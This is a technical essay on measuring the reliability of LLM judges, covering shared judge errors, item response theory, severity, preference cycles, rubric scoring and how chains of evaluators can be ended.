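All these measurements need an answer key, because votes alone can't separate a shared truth from a shared mistake. Suppose three judges grade 100 answers and vote as follows:

| Votes | Answers | Truly good, key 1 | Truly good, key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| One fails, two pass (4 answers for each lone judge) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
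| All three fail | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The majority verdict is right for every answer under key 1, but under key 2 all three judges wrongly passed 20 answers that cite a source that doesn't exist.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 96% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 100% | 80% |
| φ | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Effective votes | about 3 | 1.2 |

The votes are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the votes gives the same result. Reading a few answers would distinguish them. Under key 2, a person who checked 10 of the 60 unanimous passes at random would have an almost 99% chance of finding at least one invented source. An evaluator who read only the answers on which the judges disagree would find none.

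Known relations between items can also reveal some shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, we can tell that they have made the same mistake without knowing which claim is true.

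Counting the pairs in which both models contradict themselves gives a minimum rate of shared error without any human labels. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%. It misses the other 4 pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim. A model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so the check detects the fewest errors when models are confidently wrong. It also requires items that come in such pairs, and essays usually don't.

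### Are some items just harder?

Judges may fail on the same items because those items are hard for everyone, and Kohli's human data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 available. The draws are independent once the item is fixed, so only differences between items can correlate their errors. The ten simulated people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, or a φ of 0.08 to 0.16. The judges' φ on the same tasks was 0.33 to 0.39, so difficulty for people seems to explain a substantial part of the judges' correlation but not most of it. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

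A question can be easy for people but hard for language models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data, giving each question its own difficulty, estimated from how many models got it wrong. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of the questions can account for any correlation.

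But if a question counts as hard because most models get it wrong, a misconception that most models share will look like difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem themselves. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models.

If all nine judges on a panel fail on the same items, the majority fails on them too, whether the items are hard or the judges have learned the same bad habit. But the remedy depends on the cause. A judge from another company might help with a habit that only some models share, but a person might be needed if all of them share it. If an item has no clear answer, nobody may be able to help.

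Models sometimes appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong, and attributes some of their agreement on the same "wrong" answer to flaws in the test. Shared errors are therefore a good reason to recheck the key before concluding that the judges are wrong.

### When a panel is still worth having

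A panel can be a sensible choice even if it doesn't beat its best member. Someone without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel avoids the risk of picking a bad one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel.

Panels also seem to help more when judges give scores. Averaging scores can cancel random variation, as well as biases if one judge is strict and another lenient. *GPBam* (2026) cites an experiment with German law exams in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. On sentiment and toxicity ratings, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that two judges are enough to reduce bias and that more than three add little. However, Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel whose median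 verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

Accuracy can matter more than diversity when choosing the members. Gorbett and colleagues point out that if e1 and e2 are the shares of false claims that two judges accept, the share that both accept is

e1·e2 + φ·√[e1(1 − e1) · e2(1 − e2)]

Two independent judges that each accept 30% of false claims will both accept 9% of them, while two that each accept 10% will both accept only 4.6%, even if their errors are correlated with a φ of 0.4. In experiments with 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

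With some human labels, an evaluator can select judges for both accuracy and low redundancy. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges that were individually weaker but less redundant. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and a measure of their diversity rose by 25% to 56%. This method requires enough labeled items to compare the candidates. Choosing judges by company name takes less work but is less reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that mixing model families under a shared prompt doesn't make their errors independent.

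The remaining option is to model the shared influences on the judges, as *CARE* does. Its tests cover 12 datasets and use 11 to 20 small models as judges. On scored data, *CARE* always had the lowest error. Its largest reduction in error relative to a majority vote was 26.8%, but on that dataset its error was only 9% below that of a simple average. On the six datasets with two labels, one version of *CARE* always beat the majority vote, while the other version and Dawid and Skene's algorithm each did worse than the majority vote on three.

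Kohli doubts that this approach can recover much, because the judges' errors are so similar even across model families, but tested only simpler methods. The gains in *CARE* suggest that some shared influences can be separated, at least among small judges. By default, CARE's version for scored data assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length affects them all more strongly, the method will treat length as quality. A small set of human-rated items can guard against this.

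## Does exam theory still apply when the verdict is a score or a ranking?

A judge that gives an essay 6 out of 10 when people would give it 7 may still put essays in the right order but mark harder than people do. That is a different kind of mistake from passing a bad essay. Exam boards have long had this problem with human markers. Their usual tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which each mark depends on the candidate's ability, the question's difficulty and, in some versions, the marker's severity.

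### Ability, difficulty and severity

IRT models work with log-odds. An event with probability p has log-odds of ln[p/(1 − p)], so 0 stands for 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the log-odds of a right answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, adds the marker and allows more than two grades. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models:

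log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold k

The left side is the log-odds of receiving the higher of two neighbouring grades rather than the lower. The threshold is the extra difficulty of that step, say from 6 to 7, and is the same for every candidate and marker.

Suppose two models answer equally hard questions and each answer gets a pass or a fail. We can set the difficulty and the single threshold to 0. A severe judge grades Model A's answers and a lenient judge grades Model B's:

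| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 0 |
| Judge's severity | 1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of a pass | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 73% |

B's pass rate is 23 points higher, although A is the better model. Adding each judge's severity back to the log-odds recovers the abilities, 1 and 0. To estimate the severities, the evaluator needs some answers that both judges have graded. If the lenient judge also grades a sample of A's answers, it passes 88% of them, a log-odds of 2. The log-odds from the severe judge is 0, so the judges differ in severity by 2. Without shared answers, the same pass rates could also come from two equally strict judges and a better Model B.

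The model assumes that judges differ only in severity, so it cannot describe a judge that passes half of all answers at random, regardless of quality. More flexible IRT models add a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty and is close to zero for a random judge. None of these models requires an answer key, so if judges share a preference for long answers, the ability estimates can reflect length, as they can with the vote-based methods.

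IRT can also treat the judge as the candidate. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) does this for models that mark short answers. The ability in the formula is then the model's ability to grade. Each student's answer is a question that the model can grade rightly or wrongly, so this version does need a key.

### Severe and lenient LLM judges

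LLM judges differ in severity far more than trained human markers do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 200 points off every essay wouldn't change it. On 1,400 English essays, the judges' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

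A severe judge does the most harm at a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed when people marked them but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite did. Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to estimate the judge's average offset, then removed it from the scores, which cut this share to 10%. But 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Removing the average offset doesn't fix disagreements between the judge and people about particular essays. A single offset may also describe severity poorly. On two of the four English essay sets the judges were harsher on better essays, and on one set they were harsher on worse essays.

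A judge's severity matters much less when every judge grades every model. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five judges score 53 configurations, nearly all of them language models at various reasoning settings, on 820 problems. Their IRT model gives each problem a difficulty and a discrimination, and each judge one leniency term. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the IRT model adjusted for these differences, a configuration's estimate from any one judge was within about 0.13 log-odds units of its estimate from all five. The leaderboard spanned more than 3 units, and using one judge instead of five moved no configuration by more than three places.

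One leniency term per judge can't represent a judge that favours particular models. But the model abilities that Patel and colleagues estimated from different judges correlated at 0.996, so the judges can't have differed much in which models they favoured. A preference shared by all five judges would not show up in this correlation.

The thresholds can show a problem that agreement statistics miss. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible grades. On a sound scale, each step up requires a more hateful comment than the last. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so at least one middle grade was never the most likely one for any comment. The models still agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the violence question, even though they did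 not use its five grades as five successive steps. The usual remedy is to merge grades until the thresholds are in order.

### Reliable scores that may not be valid

Exam theory separates reliability from validity. A score is reliable if it stays about the same when the same judge or a different one grades the answer again, and valid if it measures what the evaluator wants to measure.

A panel of LLM judges can be more reliable than a panel of people and still measure something different from what the people measure. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet model to ratings from eight people and another to ratings from 17 small open LLMs. Both groups had rated the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The two models fitted similarly well, with a typical error of 0.89 points for the people and 0.83 for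 the LLMs. Reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't measurement error, was 0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the LLMs. But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Measurement error explains little of this low correlation, since perfectly reliable estimates would have correlated at about 0.41.

Part of the gap came from weak raters among both the humans and the models. With only the three expert humans and the seven largest models, the correlation between the two groups' rankings of summaries rose to 0.69.

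Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, found an even wider gap between reliability and agreement with people when judges scored computer-generated images. They gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt, identical except for typos, line breaks or a few synonyms, and treated the versions as four questions on one exam. High reliability here mostly shows that a judge's scores stay consistent when the prompt's wording or layout changes slightly. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. On the images, reliability was high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's.

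Song, Zheng and Xu found in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that how closely LLM judges agree depends on the level of detail. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored 32 models' responses to 100 writing tasks. The judges repeated this at 11 temperature settings, which control how random their output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

| What the judges have to agree on | Agreement |
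|---|---|
| The order of the 32 models | 0.99 |
| The relative scores within one model's responses | 0.72 |
| The actual scores, so that severity counts too | 0.67 |

The first figure is high partly because the models were easy to rank. Their average scores ranged from 1.2 out of 10 for a raw pretrained model to 7.8 for a reasoning model, and averaging over 100 responses cancels much of the noise. Any of the three judges would give much the same rough leaderboard. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer who trains a model on the scores of single responses.

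Song and colleagues also report, from a smaller experiment on the responses of two models, that sharing only the structure of the rubric restores 62% of total agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric for each task, the average correlation between judges was 0.24. It was 0.62 when the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them. The gain of 0.38 is about 62% of 0.62.

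They conclude that much of the agreement in the literature is an artefact of shared rubrics. A less worrying reading is that judges that write their own rubrics are answering different questions, and shared headings make them answer the same one. We wouldn't expect two examiners to agree if one marked for originality and the other for grammar. On either reading, agreement under a shared rubric can't show that the rubric contains the right criteria.

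On one task, an investment pitch for a Chinese tutoring company, the judges agreed more closely when they missed a flaw in the response. Under the ordinary rubric, Gemini gave the response 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and neither evaluation cited China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren as a problem. When the judges first had to write out background knowledge about the subject, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

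Across all the tasks, this procedure lowered agreement by 21% to 34%, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that the judges had earlier agreed because of surface polish. But the procedure also had the judges write their own rubrics. When they used the five shared headings, agreement on one of the two models was 0.70, about the same as the 0.67 under the ordinary rubric, so much of the drop may have come from judges using different rubrics. The study has no human marks, so we can't tell from it which scores were more accurate.

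### What "A" means in a pairwise verdict

Many evaluators avoid scores and ask which of two answers is better. As the first section noted, a judge that leans towards the first slot is more accurate on "A" than on "B". If the answers appear in random order, position is the only cause of such a gap. Over many pairs without ties:

accuracy on A − accuracy on B = 2 × (share of "A" verdicts) − 1

A judge that answers "A" 60% of the time is therefore 20 points more accurate on A than on B, whether its two accuracies are 90% and 70% or 60% and 40%. An evaluator can calculate this gap without an answer key, but the gap doesn't show whether the judge can tell good answers from bad. The average of the two accuracies measures that ability, and estimating it requires a key.

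### Preference cycles

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that no ranking can then match all three verdicts, since every answer loses to another.

Random errors are enough to cause cycles. Three answers form three pairs, which have eight possible sets of verdicts. Two of the eight are cycles, so a judge that tosses a coin produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes another cause. Suppose a judge ranks the answers A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for depth. Each ranking is coherent, but if the judge uses each one in a third of runs, the majority verdicts form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of runs.

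In recent tests, cycles were much rarer than coin tosses would produce. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

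Gupta and Kumar warn that such averages hide problems, because a third to two thirds of documents had at least one cycle. Most of this is expected because each document has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were cycles at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one. The judge with that rate had cycles in 33% of documents. For the judge with the most cycles, about 90% of documents would have had one if cycles occurred at random, but only half did, so its cycles were concentrated in certain documents.

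Showing each pair in both orders removes most cycles, mainly by discarding comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of forced choices. They then kept only triples in which the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these triples were cycles, but in the worst cases fewer than a fifth of the original 800 remained.

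Leaderboards usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each competitor a strength, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the difference between their strengths. The Rasch model has the same form, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

This model can't represent a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and each pair meets equally often, the model gives all three the same strength and each match even odds. If some pairs meet more often than others, the ranking depends on how often each pair meets. Suppose A beats B ten times, B beats C ten times, and C beats A in their only match. The model ranks them A, B, C, and estimates that A would beat C about 99% of the time. If instead A and B meet once and the other two pairs meet ten times each, with the same winners, the ranking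 becomes B, C, A.

In a complete round robin, the Bradley-Terry ranking always matches the ranking by number of wins, as it did for all four of Gupta and Kumar's judges. They also tried reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, this brought one judge's ranking closer to the human ranking by one pair of systems, moved another's further away by one pair, and left two unchanged.

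*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) proves that under a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, cycles become rarer as a tournament grows. Nearly all cycles come from close neighbours in the ranking, and as competitors are added, a shrinking share of triples are close neighbours. But when three small language models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, the share of triples that formed cycles stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. Evenly spaced strengths on a single scale therefore don't describe these judges well.

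Pokharel and colleagues also ran the ranking process twice, using different comparisons each time, to test how stable the result was. Of the three models, Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four datasets, even though it produced the most cycles on three of them. Llama produced the fewest cycles on every dataset, so counting cycles doesn't replace repeating the ranking.

Neither check shows that a judge's verdicts are valid. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. In Gupta and Kumar's test, Mistral Small gave coherent verdicts on about 96% of triples, but its ranking of the eight systems was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

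### Do correct criteria add up to a correct grade?

Each criterion in a yes/no rubric has a right answer, as an exam question does, but a judge can get every criterion right and still reach the wrong grade. Suppose a rubric for medical answers includes the criterion that the response makes no false claims about a certain drug. A response that discusses a different drug by mistake meets this criterion. A judge that notices the mix-up and still marks the criterion as met is therefore correct, and the response passes. Measuring the judge's accuracy on each criterion would not reveal the problem, because the flaw is in the rubric.

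Patel and colleagues try to prevent such gaps when writing the rubric. Experts split the ideal response to each of 528 GIM problems into criteria, usually about six. Each criterion must cover a single point, and together the criteria must cover everything that matters without overlapping. The team then tested the rubrics with several judge models and rewrote criteria on which the judges were often unsure.

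Even a complete list of criteria needs the right rule for combining the answers. GIM averages them, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. One of its problems is a river-crossing puzzle with a load limit. A plan that met five of six criteria would score about 83%, even if it failed the sixth by overloading the raft. Requiring a "yes" on every criterion would fail that plan, but it also compounds the judge's errors, as it did for Asgari and colleagues' security reports. An evaluator could instead make a few criteria compulsory and average the rest.

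GIM's judges also report their confidence, and the formula multiplies each criterion's score by it before averaging. If a judge is 60% confident, a criterion that the response meets adds 0.6, while a missed criterion adds nothing at any confidence. Doubt can therefore only lower a grade, which makes a hesitant judge look severe. The leniency term corrects for the judge's average hesitancy, but not for problems where the judge is more hesitant than usual.

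Averaging cancels errors only if they are at least partly independent across criteria. Human markers are prone to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the correlation between a judge's marks for the Brazilian exam's five criteria after removing what the Rasch model explains. For six cheap models, the median was 0.31 when one call returned all five marks and 0.16 when each mark had its own call. If all of this correlation is shared error, then by Kish's formula the five marks are equivalent to about 2.2 independent marks with a single call and 3.0 with separate calls. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that LLM judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people.

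### Why right/wrong grading rewards guesses

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a candidate should answer every question, since even a blind guess has some chance of earning the point. Exam boards have often discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. With five options and a quarter-point deduction, a blind guess earns nothing on average: 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

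Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks encourage confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average from answering only if p is above t.

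This calculation assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and suppose it always recognises "I don't know". It passes an answer with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, and answering pays only if this exceeds t:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Intended threshold | Actual threshold with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 33% |
| 3 points | 75% | 75% |
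| 9 points | 90% | 100% |

With a one-point penalty, the judge passes enough bad answers to make many poor guesses worthwhile. With a nine-point penalty, it fails enough good answers that even a model certain to be right gains nothing on average by answering. The actual confidence threshold for answering is (t + q0 − 1)/J, which is the Rogan-Gladen formula with t in place of the pass rate. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can therefore choose a penalty that gives the intended threshold, provided it is below 100%.

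A separate theorem by Kalai and colleagues links errors in writing answers to errors in classifying them. Suppose a question has some valid responses and many plausible wrong ones. Build a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are wrong responses picked at random. Turn the model into a classifier by calling a response valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of wrong responses. If V is the number of valid ones, then:

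rate of wrong responses ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ is how much the model and the training data differ in the total probability they give to the responses the classifier accepts. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining.

The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each wrong response it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so the share of wrong responses it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. If it rejects valid responses, the model must be giving them too little probability. Apart from δ, the missing probability has to go to other rejected responses. The valid ones among these have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to wrong ones. For a person's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, a classifier error rate of 20% means the model gives a wrong date with a probability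 of at least 39.7% minus δ.

This classifier only compares a probability with a cut-off, whereas an LLM judge can reason about the answer or consult a reference solution. The inequality also holds in only one direction, so a model whose classifier makes no mistakes may still write many wrong answers. The theorem therefore allows a model to judge better than it writes. A judge would need to do that to save more than half the human labels under the limit Dorner and colleagues proved.

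## When must an evaluation include its own evaluators?

An LLM judge can be wrong, so a careful developer checks it. The checker, whether another language model or a person, can also be wrong and needs checking too. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this the problem of infinite monitoring chains, and *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) compares it to the old joke about a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, "all the way down".

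*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* illustrates the problem with a story from Plato's *Republic*. A ship's owner must pick a pilot from a crew who all claim to be the best, but knows hardly more about navigation than they do. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests giving the crew a multiple-choice exam on sailing, and argues that the owner could mark it without knowing the answers.

### Can an exam end the chain?

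Applied to judges, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever grades work is also taking a test, because each verdict is right or wrong.
2. The verdicts come from a short list of labels, so a test of a given length has finitely many possible results.
3. A complete set of equations describes those results, whatever the subject of the test.
4. The chain can therefore stop "after one step": judges grade the work, and the equations grade the judges.

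Corrada-Emmanuel's example is DevAI, a set of 55 app-building tasks for AI agents, with 365 requirements in total. A judge marks each requirement as completed or not, so the judging is a two-option exam with 365 questions. The NTQR documentation makes a stronger claim: "Only multiple-choice exams can terminate endless monitoring chains".

Treating grading as a test is sound wherever verdicts are labels. Corrada-Emmanuel also holds that evaluation gets easier and simpler as the chain grows, but this is true only of the format. An app may have thousands of lines of code while its verdict is one of two words, but someone still has to run the app to check that verdict.

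The equations are complete in the sense that they include every possible result, but there are many such results. If a judge marks 200 of DevAI's requirements as completed and 165 as not, 33,366 evaluations of the judge remain possible, ranging from always right to always wrong.

Three judges with independent errors would narrow this down to two mirror-image solutions. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues concede that somebody must then choose between them and that "Supervision is always necessary", but a little supervision may be enough. With the three example judges used earlier to explain the vote-based method, an answer that all three pass has a 98% chance of being good under one solution and 2% under the other, so a person who reads one such answer will usually pick the right solution. But LLM judges' errors are far from independent, and reading one answer doesn't correct for that.

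The most persuasive part of the argument is that an arithmetic check doesn't require a supervisor cleverer than the models being checked. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare their alarm to a smoke detector, a car's thermometer and a steam engine's governor, all much simpler than the things they monitor. They argue that if we could control advanced AI only with something equally intelligent, AI would be the first technology with that requirement.

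A simple device is easier to check. Anyone can add three numbers and see that NTQR's published alarm threshold for the MT-Bench example was wrong. But measuring how often an alarm fails requires known test cases. A manufacturer can test a smoke detector with real smoke to learn how often it misses a fire. To learn how often the no-knowledge alarm misses a bad panel, we would need panels whose accuracy we already know, which requires an answer key.

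### The answer key as one more test taker

If all the judges make the same mistake, their verdicts don't conflict, so the alarm doesn't detect it. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Counting verdicts also can't show that a test is valid, or even that it has right answers. Corrada-Emmanuel responds by doubting the answer key as well. Whoever wrote the key has in effect taken the same exam, so the evaluator can treat the key as the answers of one more test taker on the panel.

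Suppose two judges pass 70 and 68 of 100 answers, and a human key passes 30. Based on the judges' totals alone, both could be up to 98% accurate on both good and bad answers. When the key is evaluated along with them, the limit for all three falls to 60%, which triggers an alarm set at 80%. At least one of the three must be less than 80% accurate on good or bad answers, but the alarm doesn't identify which. The judges' agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, since both may be too lenient, so someone has to read the disputed answers.

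Treating the experts' answer key as a third test taker also loses information. Scored against that key, both the panel and GPT-4 were less than 50% accurate on at least one label in the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. When the key is treated as a test taker, the smallest counts for "a", "b" and "tie" are still 4, 10 and 3. The ceiling stays at 68% and an alarm set at 50% doesn't fire, so the evaluator can prove that the graders failed only by trusting the experts.

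### People, programs and proof checkers

Most developers end the chain of evaluators with people, who label a small sample that is used to correct many verdicts. Dorner and colleagues show that the labour this saves is limited. Whether human labels end the chain depends on what they mean. If "better" means "preferred by our users", the users' choices define the answer key, and apart from slips the only worry is sample size. If the question is whether a mathematical proof is valid, an expert can be wrong, so the expert's labels may need checking too.

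*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of human-graded proofs written by language models, reports two checks on its graders. Four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, and about 10% of all the proofs were graded twice. Double grading reveals carelessness and unclear instructions, but it can't reveal a mistake that both graders make.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from fixed rules. People can inspect those rules and run a second checker written by someone else, so they have little reason to grade its verdicts one by one. This counts against NTQR's "only", because we trust the checker by understanding how it works, without treating its past verdicts as an exam. But its acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Similarly, a program that runs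 tests on code can show that the code passes them, but not that they cover everything the user needs.

### The No-Data Algorithm

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test a judge without any reference labels. The method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing it. Here both parties know the rubric, a list of yes/no criteria. The secret is the rule that turns the answers into a label, such as "pass if most answers are yes". The judge claims to know the rule, and a verifier, which can be a program or another model, tests the claim on every item:

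1. The judge produces a new item that it says deserves the same label as the original.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. In one, the two items must get the same answer on every criterion. In the other, each relevant part of the original must have a counterpart in the new item that gives the same answers, even when compound criteria such as "A or B" are split into their parts.
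3. If the judge fails, the item counts as a failure. If it passes, the two play again, for up to r rounds.

The algorithm's main result is the success rate, the share of items on which the judge passes every round, though it also reverses some of the labels that failed. De Wynter proves that a judge that knows the labels always passes, while one that doesn't passes r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or 1.6% for three rounds.

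The theorem assumes that the label depends only on the criteria and the rule, that the verifier applies the criteria correctly, and that an ignorant judge can prepare for only one of the challenges. Even under these assumptions, 1/4 looks too low for an ignorant judge's chance of passing a round. A judge that has prepared for one challenge passes whenever the verifier picks it, which is half the time. The proof halves this again to account for luck, without a clear justification. At 1/2 per round, an ignorant judge would survive three rounds 12.5% of the time, though extra rounds would make up for the higher pass rate.

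A more serious problem is that neither challenge tests the label. Suppose someone takes the essay on Hume from the first section and replaces "the sun will rise" with "bread will nourish us" throughout. The new essay gets the same answers on every criterion and has the same structure, so it should pass both challenges even if the person who made the swap doesn't know how many criteria an essay must meet to pass.

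In one of de Wynter's experiments, a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, labelled strings of zeros and ones by a rubric it had been trained on. Its success rate was 100%, but its labels were only 62% accurate on a set where guessing would give 50%. De Wynter takes a high success rate with low accuracy as a sign that a judge is uninformed, but a user without the correct labels would see only the success rate.

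The method did better on a realistic task, judging a chatbot's responses in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1 acted as both judge and verifier on 515 responses. Its success rate was about 87% with the intended rubric and about 1% with a largely unrelated one. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small model with no known competence in West Frisian, reached only about 35% with the intended rubric. The success rate therefore separated the better judge from the worse one, but it overstated GPT-4.1's accuracy, which was 76% against labels from native speakers. Kappa among three models, a simpler warning sign, also worked here, falling from 0.39 to 0 when the rubric was wrong.

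The verifier in that experiment was itself an LLM judge, and de Wynter chose its prompts by their performance on human-labelled examples, so the experiment still relied on labels at an earlier stage. *The No-Data Algorithm*, de Wynter's plain-language account of the method, adds that success establishes trust in a prompt but not in the model behind it. Trusting the model would require a "meta-meta evaluator".

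### When could a judge's errors change the conclusion?

None of these stopping points gives certainty, but few evaluations need it. NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* notes that logic can't set the level of performance a judge must reach, because the costs of mistakes differ between applications. The conclusion that the evaluation is meant to support can set it:

1. Write down the conclusion, such as "A is more accurate than B".
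2. Choose a range of error rates that the judge could plausibly have on each model.
3. Check whether any combination of rates in that range would reverse the conclusion, given the verdicts.
4. If none would, stop. If some would, measure the judge, then ask the same question about the labels used to measure it.

The chain of evaluators ends at the first level whose plausible errors no longer matter. The range of error rates treated as plausible has to be wide, because nobody has measured the judge at this stage. It also has to allow the rates to differ between models, since errors that favour one model distort a comparison most.

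*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models' safety in ten countries, includes a check of this kind. Its researchers flipped the judge's labels at plausible error rates in 1,000 simulations, and their main findings held. But random flips tend to cancel, so the simulations are weak evidence that the findings would hold if the judge favoured some models. A worst-case check is more convincing. The study excluded 1.4% of the local models' responses to attacks because of technical faults, and counting them all as successful attacks moved the correlation between two of its safety measures only from −0.81 to −0.79.

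### An exact-match test

Suppose two models score 85% and 70% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and a program compares the letters they choose with the answer key. The program may misread some oddly formatted answers. If it misgraded 1% of each model's answers, the 15-point gap could shrink by at most 2 points, so the evaluation doesn't need to measure the program's accuracy.

Errors in the answer key are a bigger concern. On a question with a wrong key, the program may mark the first model's wrong answer correct and the second model's correct answer wrong. If 3% of the key is wrong, the first model's true lead could therefore be up to 6 points smaller than its measured lead, which is enough to erase a 5-point lead but not a 15-point one.

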